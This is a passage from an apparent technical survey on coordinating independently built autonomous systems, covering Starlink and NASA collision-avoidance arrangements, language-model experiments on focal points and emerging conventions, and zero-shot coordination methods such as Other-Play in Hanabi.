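The simplest remedy is to let only one side move. Under a 2021 agreement, SpaceX makes every avoidance manoeuvre between a Starlink satellite and a NASA satellite. NASA shares its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them afterwards, which leaves time for three screening cycles. Hejduk and colleagues, several of whom work for NASA or SpaceX, judge the arrangement effective but doubt that it would work for many large constellations, because one side bears the whole burden of avoidance and the other gives up last-minute changes.

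SpaceX does most of the manoeuvring even where it has no such agreement. Its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. By SpaceX's count, other operators' satellites moved to avoid a Starlink satellite fewer than 20 times in the same period outside formal arrangements.

The difference in thresholds probably explains much of this. In the example above, the Starlink satellite moves once the predicted miss distance falls below about 410 metres, while the typical operator waits until it falls below about 225 metres, by which time the Starlink satellite has usually moved. The more cautious operator moves first, which breaks the symmetry without any agreement or message. This works only while the thresholds differ. If a second large constellation adopted SpaceX's threshold, satellites from the two constellations would more often decide to move at the same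 time.

SpaceX uses a different arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way up or down. The passing satellite is responsible for avoidance while the conjunction is still far off, and SpaceX takes over shortly before it. This gives two chances to resolve each conjunction, but SpaceX still needs to know what the passing satellite did to decide whether to act.

### Aeolus and OneWeb

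Operators without an agreement have to contact each other case by case. In August 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) learned that its Earth-observation satellite Aeolus might hit one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. According to Borowitz and colleagues, ESA contacted SpaceX about a week ahead. SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move, because the probability of a collision was only about 1 in 50,000. When the estimate later rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, ESA wrote again, received no answer and moved Aeolus. SpaceX later explained that a bug in its e-mail system had kept the messages from its team.

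ESA's decision was safe only if the Starlink satellite stayed on its path. SpaceX's first reply suggested that it would, but SpaceX sent that reply before the estimated probability of a collision rose. Its silence afterwards could have meant that it still had no plans to move the satellite or that it was about to do so. The Space Review reports that David Goldstein of SpaceX later acknowledged the computer problem and said it had been a long holiday weekend. He agreed with ESA that operators could not go on coordinating by individual e-mails.

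In the spring of 2021, OneWeb, which runs another internet constellation, moved a satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. OneWeb described the event as a close call and said that SpaceX had switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer clear. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss and that the probability of collision had never reached the level at which a satellite needed to move. If OneWeb's account is right, people had to make an automated satellite's path predictable before another operator could safely avoid it.

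SpaceX now staffs a telephone line for other operators around the clock, and messages to its urgent e-mail address also page the staff on duty. These measures would probably have prevented the lapse in communication in 2019, but they still depend on people having time to talk.

### Claiming responsibility in the Starling experiment

NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, was due to fly in or near one of Starlink's orbital shells (layers of satellites at the same altitude). NASA and SpaceX therefore designed a joint automated procedure for avoiding collisions and tested it in an extended mission called Starling 1.5.

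A computer on the ground keeps the current planned orbit of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new plan, the computer compares it with all the others and returns the results, with a target of less than a minute. An operator can submit a plan in one of three ways:

- as a candidate, to find out what conjunctions it would cause
- as a candidate that becomes the official plan if it causes no serious conjunction
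- as a definitive plan, which the satellite will follow whatever the result.

If two definitive plans conflict, the conjunction appears on a shared board with the status "none", meaning nobody has taken responsibility for it. Either operator can then accept or refuse responsibility. An operator that accepts must submit a new plan that removes the danger without creating another serious conjunction, and the other operator should avoid changing its satellite's course. An operator might refuse because its satellite has no thrusters, the warning came too late, or it considers the risk acceptable. The other operator then knows that it must act.

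The designers first considered letting the computer reject any plan that conflicted with an existing one. This was simple, but the operator that submitted second would always have had to move. Operators that updated their orbits often would have done more than their share of the moving, and others could have gained by updating less often. The designers also rejected a central authority that assigned the roles, because operators would have had to reveal too much about their satellites, and different countries were unlikely to accept the same authority.

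Voluntary claims leave a version of the doorway problem, since each operator would prefer the other to use the fuel. If operator A has to commit 24 hours before a conjunction and operator B only 12 hours before, B can wait until A gives in. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose that licensing authorities issue guidance on fair shares and check the board's records afterwards.

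NASA postponed the start from January to May 2024 because one of the four satellites needed very frequent software reboots. For the experiment, the planners set the threshold for action far below the usual level so that harmless conjunctions could serve as tests. Staff handled any serious ones manually. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through the screening service, then autonomously planned and carried out a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

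This was a real success between two separately developed planning systems, although their makers had agreed on the procedure beforehand. The case was also fairly easy, because one side offered to move and the other cooperated. NASA's account gives no failure rate and describes no case in which each side wanted the other to move.

### Right of way by mass or catalogue number

A fixed rule for which satellite moves would remove the need to volunteer. Borowitz and colleagues simulated a year of traffic among 5,824 satellites under five such rules. Without manoeuvres, there were 11,811 conjunctions with a collision probability above 1 in 100,000. The rules reduced that to between 9,393 and 10,175. Making the lighter satellite move used much less fuel than making the heavier one move, largely because some older, heavy satellites have inefficient thrusters.

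Mass is less useful for assigning roles than it seems. The databases sometimes listed different masses, owners or countries for the same satellite, so Borowitz and colleagues had to compile a single authoritative list for the simulation. In real traffic, two operators using different databases could each conclude that the other's satellite was lighter, and neither would move. The simulation could not show such failures because it assumed perfect information and compliance.

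When a rule produced a tie, the satellite with the lower catalogue number moved. These numbers break ties as reliably as aircraft addresses do, but using them alone would leave most of the moving to older satellites, which have lower numbers.

The commercial service Satcat uses a protocol that assigns roles to satellites by manoeuvrability and expects those that cannot manoeuvre to stand down, according to its *Rules of the Road*. If an operator has declared nothing and its satellite belongs to the class that avoids collisions automatically, the service marks the satellite as "assumed to mitigate", according to Satcat's *Operator Coordination*.

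This is recognition in the full sense, and it is most useful when only one of the two satellites belongs to that class. If both do, the label suggests that both will move but doesn't show in which direction.

### When one manoeuvre sets off others

Avoidance can also cause trouble inside a single fleet. In *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that when a satellite dodges debris, it moves closer to a neighbour in its own constellation. That neighbour then has to dodge too, and the disturbance passes from satellite to satellite. They compare this to a traffic jam that forms for no visible reason when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front.

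Their model consists of identical satellites in a ring, each reacting to the one ahead. Let xᵢ be the deviation of satellite i's gap from its normal value, and vᵢ the deviation of its speed. The satellite changes its speed at the rate

dvᵢ/dt = α₁xᵢ − α₂vᵢ + α₃vᵢ₋₁.

Here α₁ is its sensitivity to the gap, α₂ its sensitivity to its own speed and α₃ its sensitivity to the speed of the satellite ahead. If the satellite ahead speeds up and slows down with frequency ω, the next one does the same, with its swings multiplied by a factor g, where

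g² = (α₁² + α₃²ω²) / ((α₁ − ω²)² + α₂²ω²).

The disturbance does not grow from one satellite to the next, at any frequency, if α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0.5, in arbitrary units, the expression is negative, and at ω² = 0.5 each satellite swings 22% more than the one ahead. After ten satellites, the disturbance is more than seven times as large. Raising α₂ to 2 and α₃ to 1 satisfies the condition, and the same disturbance shrinks to 13% of its original size after ten satellites.

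Satellites that react strongly to a shrinking gap are therefore the most likely to pass on a disturbance. Weaker reactions would stop the cascade, but the satellites would need more space between them, so fewer would fit in the shell.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues estimated the three sensitivities from more than 14 billion published Starlink positions. Starlink consistently violated the stability condition. They then looked for actual cascades and classed 81.4% of the manoeuvres between Starlink satellites as part of one. A single manoeuvre to avoid an outside object set off up to 41 more. In June 2023, a NASA weather satellite came close to a Starlink satellite and set off a chain of 22 steps.

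The mathematics is sound for the ring but applies less well to the real constellation, because each satellite in the model reacts only to its nearest neighbour. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a Starlink satellite checks a new path against all the objects in its excerpt of the catalogue and rejects it if it creates another serious risk. This should stop many cascades at the first step, but not all. Hejduk and colleagues also write that a manoeuvre sometimes causes a problem more than twelve hours later, and that SpaceX accepts that it will then need another manoeuvre.

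The figure of 81.4% may also be much too high because of how Chen and colleagues identified cascades. They counted a neighbour's manoeuvre as part of a chain if the gap had shrunk and the neighbour later slowed down to widen it. But Starlink satellites often make small daily corrections to stay in their boxes, and some of these would fit the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that cascades waste about 80% of the constellation's potential lifetime, assuming that each satellite has fuel for 350 avoidance manoeuvres. SpaceX's later figures make an early fuel shortage look less likely. In the half-year to May 2026, its newer satellites manoeuvred at a rate of about 46 times a year and its older ones about 36 times. At those rates, fuel for 350 manoeuvres would last seven to ten years. The figures do not separate manoeuvres around other Starlink satellites from those around outside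 objects, so they cannot be used to determine how common cascades are.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite react to the neighbour behind as well as the one ahead. The disturbance then spreads in both directions and fades, as in a row of masses joined by springs and dampers. When they replayed a year of recorded events with this rule, extra manoeuvres fell by about 80%. SpaceX could introduce such a rule across its own fleet, but in a shell shared by two operators, each would have to rely on the other's satellites to react compatibly.

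### Manoeuvres and failures up to 2026

The number of Starlink manoeuvres has risen steeply.

| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | More than 25,000 |
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The 2023 figure comes from Borowitz and colleagues, and the November 2024 and May 2025 figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives the two latest figures and puts the year's total at more than three times the 2024 total.

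The increase does not measure how much more dangerous the orbits have become, because the constellation has also grown and SpaceX has lowered its threshold. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that the threshold changed during the period of the largest jump. Chen and colleagues used a Starlink threshold of 1 in 100,000. In the example at the start of this section, lowering that to 3 in 10 million means a satellite moves for objects passing within about 410 metres instead of about 310. About 70% more passing objects would then trigger a manoeuvre, even if traffic stayed the same.

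Few other operators publish comparable figures. OneWeb said in March 2023 that it carried out six to eight manoeuvres a day, which is roughly five a year for each of its 500 or so satellites. This rate is far lower than Starlink's, but OneWeb flies in different orbits and may use a different threshold.

SpaceX also has to report cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. It listed 22 for the six months to May 2026, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

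| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites not yet properly screened | 5 |
| Interruption of the US military's data service | 3 |
| Missing or inaccurate plans for a satellite that manoeuvres | 2 |

Only the last two cases clearly involved another satellite that was steering, one Russian and the other European (HydroGNSS-2). So far, objects that drift unpredictably seem to cause Starlink more failures than objects that steer. But the list comes from SpaceX itself and covers a period when Starlink had few large automated neighbours.

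Screening has become much faster for operators that take part. SpaceX now offers a free service that typically returns results less than a minute after an operator submits a plan, according to its *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. SpaceX updates Starlink's own positions in the system hourly. If A and B from the earlier example both used the service, one could learn of the other's plan hours before the burn. They would still need a way to decide which one should change its plan.

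The US government is building a civil counterpart, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* lists OneWeb, Iridium and Planet Labs among the other companies testing it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is also preparing an international standard, *Space systems — Space Traffic Coordination* (2025), which had reached the committee draft stage in January 2025.

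These services are of little help with operators that don't take part in them. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their planned orbits or contact details. Three of the five objects that its satellites dodged most often in the six months to May 2026 belonged to Chinese organisations. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites that year. The United States replied that its own tracking had shown no significant probability of collision, and that it knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX beforehand.

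## Language models that must match a partner they cannot contact

Satellite operators usually know which satellite is approaching, so their records cannot show how they would act if they did not. A robotaxi drives differently from a human-driven car, which makes it hard to separate the effect of recognising it from the effect of how it drives. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow a cleaner test because a researcher can change the few words that describe the partner in the written task, called a prompt, and keep the rest the same.

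### Naming the same city, or a different one

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. In the coordination version, the researchers told the model that another language model was answering the same question, and that both would earn a reward only if their answers matched. In the divergence version, the answers had to differ. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, with no memory of its earlier answers. The researchers also tested 301 people in the United States, who were paired with other people and could win a dollar.

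The agreement rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random, one from each group, are the same. If a share pᵢ of one group and a share qᵢ of the other give answer i, the rate is Σ pᵢqᵢ. With two options and the same shares in both groups, this is the shared-bias formula for robots in a corridor.

| Pair | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
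| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Different models gave the same answer more often than people did, even when nobody had asked them to match. Similar training data probably explain much of this. Some of the models are also related, since three of the DeepSeek models are adaptations of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

The models also changed their answers when they had to match. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers in the picking version and 79% in the coordination version. The letter E, the most common in English text, rose from 8% to 50%.

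The same similarity is a handicap when the answers have to differ, as when two identical robots meet at a doorway. The answers from Google's Gemma 3 matched 92% of the time when it tried to match and 93% when it tried to differ. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two runs of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, so the models could vary their answers much more than they did when they tried to differ.

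### Telling a model who its partner is

Ballestero and colleagues then changed the description of the partner from another language model to "another person", or to "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". The table shows how agreement changed, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Partner described as | When trying to match | When trying to differ |
|---|---|---|
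| A person | +0.9 (1.1) | +1.2 (1.5) |
| A person using a copy | +1.7 (1.4) | −2.0 (2.4) |

None of these average effects differs significantly from zero. The standard errors are consistent with a change of a few points, but not with a large one.

The models' reasoning reflected the new wording. Another language model classified what they wrote before answering. Models told that their partner was a "person" usually either assumed a human or did not mention the partner's identity. Describing the partner as a copy changed the reasoning more. Models that had to differ wrote about 36% more and mentioned random choice more often. Models that had to match guessed less about what would occur to their partner and more often looked for an answer that would stand out to anyone trying to match. This counts as recognition, but it made little difference to how often their answers agreed.

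The one exception was models that do not reason step by step before answering. They got significantly better at differing when they learned that the partner was using a copy of the same model. This makes sense, because any predictable choice fails if an exact copy will make it too.

The result for the person description is weaker than it looks, because the researchers only compared runs of the same model under the same description. They never paired a model with a real person. Suppose a model always answers E when told its partner is a language model and always answers A when told its partner is a person. It would agree with itself 100% of the time in both cases, but switching to A would make it far better at matching people, since 73% of the people in the coordination version chose A and only 6% chose E.

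A rough estimate from the published lists of common answers is that models and people would have matched about 30% of the time. The estimate multiplies the shares of the five most common answers on each side and averages over the twelve questions. Two people matched 31% of the time, so a model that thought it was playing another model would have matched a person about as often as another person would. Recognising its partner as a person could have raised the model's rate to about 49%, but only if it also knew the most common human answer to every question.

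Some of that knowledge depends on the date. When asked for a month, 36% of the people said November, presumably because they took the survey on 24 November. The researchers also questioned the models that month, but the models' most common answer was January.

### Focal points that people see and models miss

Aharon and colleagues compared models with people on multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment, which had tested about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. Participants either picked an option, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

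In the picking task, the pooled answers of seven models agreed more than people's answers did. In the coordination task, the pooled models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models from the same family agreed more often than the mixed pool. On the Nottingham coordination task, Llama models scored 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

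The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on everyday knowledge.

| Options | Most people's choice when matching or guessing | Models' tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever option came first |
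| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Chocolate when matching |

On the last question, two people trying to match would have agreed 87% of the time and two models 54%. A prime number can work as a focal point when both partners look for primes, but few people would notice that 1979 is prime.

The models had correct information that their partner was another language model, and they often explained that they had chosen the first option because such a partner would probably do so too. But the order of the options varied between runs, so choosing the first one often led to different answers. Recognising a partner as a machine can therefore make coordination worse if it triggers a mistaken stereotype.

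More reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose by the order of the list. When the researchers advised models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models settled on Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They then coordinated with each other about as well as people did, scoring 2.86 to people's 2.88, but most people had chosen Florida, so a model paired with a person would still usually have failed.

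### Mixing a model's answers with people's

Aharon and colleagues also mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of the human participants and measured how much the coordination score fell compared with people alone. In one version of the prompt, they described the partner as another language model. In the other, they asked the model to imagine that it came from the city in question and had a human partner from the same city, and to choose what both would like.

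| Partner described as | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| A human from the same city | −0.09 | −0.49 |

Unlike the agreement rates within one model, these scores depend on what real people chose, and they suggest that the description of the partner can matter. But the second prompt also gave the model a home town and advice on how to choose, and either could explain the improvement. The mixed group also includes pairs of people and pairs of model answers, so the effect on a pair of one person and one model could be larger or smaller than the table shows. A cleaner test would change only "human" to "language model" in the prompt and compare the model's answers directly with people's.

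The model coordinated well with people in a game with positions, without any description of the people it played with. In this game, the Bargaining Table, two players occupy different squares on a 9 × 9 board scattered with numbered discs. Each player secretly assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Each disc poses the same problem as the doorway, because both players want it but a dispute hurts both.

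The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of university students. Together, the model and a student earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students and a loss of 42 for two players who both claimed every disc. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player scored highest of these, with 66 points when paired with the students. The prompt called the partner only "the other player", but both the students and the model could see which player was nearer to a disc and use that to decide who should take it.

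The quality of the model still mattered. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B as a partner, the students' average fell from 32 points to 19.

### Making way under two sets of driving rules

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, ran a driving experiment. They trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on US rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. GPT-4 generated the training examples and people reviewed them. A vision model then described traffic scenes to both versions, and each chose what to do.

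Two models without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two specialised models failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised model had learned a rule that works when all parties follow it, but the two rules are incompatible.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the conflicting rules. To measure that, the researchers would also have needed to test two models both trained on US rules. If that pair had also failed often, the extra training itself would have caused some of the failures.

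Knowing where the other driver had trained would have helped either model predict which side that driver would take, but knowing only that it was a machine would not have. Real cars have an easier solution, because both can look up which country they are in and follow its law. But no law covers some habits, such as which side robots learned by accident to pass on during training.

### How a convention spreads among copies

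In all the experiments above, the partners could not learn from earlier meetings. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of one model met repeatedly in random pairs. In each meeting, both copies chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each copy could see its last five meetings but was not told who its partner was or that it belonged to a larger group.

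With each of the four models tested, all 24 copies eventually settled on the same letter, and three of the models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 copies also agreed on a letter. In a similar game, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that when language models reached a convention at all, they did so two to 28 times faster than the simple agents of the classical model.

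With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 began with almost no preference, so asking a single copy to choose a letter would not have revealed the bias that emerged later. After a match it nearly always repeated the same letter, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's letter about 97% of the time. By the third meeting it chose M 56% of the time, because it responded differently to histories that were identical except for which letter was which. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The slight preference for M grew as copies met one another, so they usually settled on M.

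Switching after a mismatch works in this game because the partners keep changing, but it would work badly for two robots stuck in the same corridor. If two copies of Llama 3.1 chose different letters and then met again, both would probably switch. Based on the published probabilities, they would match only 5% of the time on the second attempt and about 53% of the time on the third, which is little better than tossing coins.

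Ashery and colleagues also overturned conventions by adding copies that always used the other letter. The share of copies that had to do this to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are new. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and knew that the best choice after a match is to repeat the same move. The models may simply be reproducing what they have read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that even agents that know the game can converge only if they adapt to the choices they encounter.

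Both points can be true. If two companies' models were trained on the same research on coordination, that gives them a shared way of playing, wherever it came from. But the objection limits how far the finding extends, because machines may not do as well in situations their training data never covered.

### When the models come from different makers

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put eight agents from each of three models into one population. Each agent's memory started with 20 copies of a meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and each model's agents had a different label. In each meeting, one agent gave a label and the other added it to its memory. The prompt included no reward for agreement and no information about the other agents.

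In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models from a family took part, the stronger one's label won 67% to 83% of the time. Strength had less influence when the researchers mixed three models of similar size (Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5). Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, respectively, which is not clearly different from chance.

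Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation from evolutionary game theory. If xₖ is the share of answers that use label k, and wₖ is the strength of the model that started with it, then

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σₗ wₗxₗ²).

One unit of time τ is how long an agent takes to replace its whole memory. The fitted strengths for the three Gemma 4 models, from largest to smallest, are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. When each label has a third of the answers, the equation predicts that the largest model's label initially grows at 13% per unit of time and the middle one's at 5%, while the smallest one's shrinks at 18%. The equation's predictions correlate only moderately with the measured changes (r = 0.65), but the largest model's label won 78% of the trials.

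A model with high strength uses the majority label in its memory more often than that label occurs there, so it keeps using its own label for longer while the others pick it up. Among separately built machines, a shared habit might likewise come from the system that is slowest to change rather than the one with the best rule.

Language models may not all agree on one label. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) examines mixed populations that split into groups with different preferred labels. A label can then spread from one group to another only if their members interact and adopt the labels they receive.

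### People and models describing the same shapes

Conventions seem harder to form between people and models. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs look at the same ten figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure, the other tried to pick it out, and both then saw the result. They swapped roles every round for 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times.

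| Pair | Correct in first ten rounds | Correct in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% |

People soon shortened their descriptions from about 20 words to six, often using comparisons such as "the ice skater". Copies of GPT-5 gave geometric descriptions of nearly 60 words throughout. They understood each other poorly at first, so their later success came from adjusting during the game, not just from being identical. When paired with a person, GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse its wording after a successful description than after a failed one, so it lacked the habit of repeating what worked, which had spread conventions among copies of Llama.

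Neither side was told what its partner was, but by the end 83% of the people paired with GPT-5 believed it was an AI. The pairs still did poorly. The poor results may themselves have led people to suspect an AI, perhaps late in the game, so this doesn't prove that recognition is useless.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and shorten them over time. Its messages became as brief as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures as well as a similar style. They also cite an experiment with pictures of baskets in which even pairs of models failed to form conventions. Success between copies therefore depends on the task and the model.

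People change their behaviour when they know they are dealing with a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in the short run by not cooperating, and let them exchange messages. The most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was to cooperate every time. The model behaved much the same way in every condition, so the difference came from the people. Overall cooperation was no lower with the AI.

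### From words to moving vehicles

Some features of these experiments make coordination look harder than it is for vehicles. A robot in a corridor can correct its course several times a second as the other robot moves, but a model naming a city must answer without seeing any of its partner's response. Vehicles also differ in position, and a difference of this kind helped people and GPT-oss-120B divide the discs without knowing anything about each other.

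Other features of the experiments make coordination look easier than it would be for vehicles. In most of them, both partners received the same question in the same words, whereas two vehicles have separate sensors. The aircraft simulations showed how badly a pair can do when each side relies on the other having the same view. Shuffling the answer options created a mild version of this problem, which was enough to make the rule of choosing the first option fail.

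When different models had to give different answers, they gave the same one only 9% of the time, but most of the questions had dozens of possible answers. A car at a narrow gap can only go or wait, so two separately built cars could often choose the same action there, even if they would rarely match on a question with many possible answers, such as naming a city.

In the one task Aharon and colleagues based on real geography, models had to use a map and a starting point to predict where each of 65 missing hikers had been found. Advising the models to think about human movement and landmarks helped only when the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature, where it cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Predictions that accurate may help a search team, but they are far too coarse for steering a vehicle.

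The closest parallel on the road is a standoff between robotaxis, where a language model has time to choose among a few actions. Telling the model that the other car is a robotaxi would help little without also telling it whether that company's cars usually reverse, wait or press forward when blocked.

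## Predicting how separately built systems will behave together

A company can test its machines alone, among people or with copies of themselves far more easily than with a rival's machines. Machines that do well in those tests can still fail almost every time they meet a rival's. Suppose design A passes on the right 99% of the time and design B passes on the left 99% of the time. Two copies of A pass each other safely in 98% of meetings, and so do two copies of B. But A and B pass each other safely only when one of them takes its less usual side, which happens in about 2% of meetings.

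If A goes right with probability p and B with probability q, the shared-bias formula for the corridor becomes

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A design that gets past copies of itself in 98% of meetings could be going right either 99% or 1% of the time. Two designs that both score 98% will therefore pass each other in either 98% or 2% of meetings, and the scores do not show which. Engineers could calculate the answer without testing the two together if they also recorded which side each design chose.

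Designs that fail the same tests can still work together. Suppose two machines meet at a doorway, where design C always goes and design D always yields. Two copies of C would collide and two copies of D would deadlock, so both designs fail their tests. But C and D would get through without trouble, because D would let C go first.

A record of each design's habits is enough to predict how the machines will behave together only if they do not react to each other. If design A changes course in response to its partner, a record of A running with copies of itself may not show how it will behave with design B, because B may do things that a copy of A never does.

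### Working with unfamiliar partners

Two research fields deal with the gap between how well a system works with copies of itself (self-play) and with separately built partners (cross-play). The older one, ad hoc teamwork, studies agents that join unfamiliar partners, such as a robot joining an existing football team. The newcomer usually has time to learn what its teammates can do and how they play.

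In zero-shot coordination, agents have no time to learn about each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which learning rule designers should agree on beforehand if they will build their agents independently and then put them together once, with fixed strategies. They give driverless cars from different firms as an example. This is an easier problem than the one facing a Waymo and a Zoox, because designers who agree on a learning rule have already settled something about how their products will behave towards each other.

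Zero-shot coordination fits cars that meet at speed, but ad hoc teamwork is a better fit for a standoff on a narrow street because each car has time to learn whether the other tends to reverse.

### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues illustrate their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but when agents that trained separately are paired, they usually choose different levers and average only 0.11. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that a stranger can also single out, which makes it a focal point like the one house on Schelling's map.

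The designer first lists the symmetries of the task, which are ways of swapping labels that change nothing important. In every training game, the program draws one of these swaps at random and applies it to the partner. Formally, it looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected score and φ is the random swap. An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets partners whose "third lever" could be any of the nine, so the habit stops paying.

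In the corridor, the symmetry is a swap of left and right. Other-Play would make this swap for the partner in half the training games, so a robot would get past half the time whichever side it favoured. The method therefore cannot solve a perfectly symmetrical corridor in one attempt. If the robots start slightly off-centre, it can find the rule "move away from the side the other robot is on", which stays the same when left and right are swapped. Where the law tells everyone to keep right, left and right are not interchangeable, so the designer should leave the swap off the list of symmetries.

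### What self-play scores hide

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for up to 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, varying the network's design and the random starting point. The extra task in the table is predicting whether a card is playable.

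| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from near failure to near success. The agents had invented private codes. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner in cross-play took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

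The extra task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, presumably because it ties an agent's choices to facts about the cards that any partner can use. Other-Play also left some codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not change that rule.

Training agents to reason about their partners did not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues tested agents that reasoned up to five levels deep about each other, and none averaged more than 2.5 points in cross-play.

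They also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without telling them anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent was a much better partner for people, even though it was trained without any human data.

Training agents to work with strangers can make them perform worse with copies of themselves. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a method that, at its first level, trains agents to use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, the method scored 20.52 points in self-play (with copies) and 20.41 in cross-play (with separately trained agents), compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. A company that judged the two methods by self-play would choose Other-Play, even though it does worse with strangers.

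### Methods and results from 2025 and 2026

Most of this research treats agents from separate training runs of the same code as strangers, but rival companies would write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by training Other-Play agents to play the card game Yokai with 22 variants of the code. They discarded the 11 variants whose agents played poorly with their own partners. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

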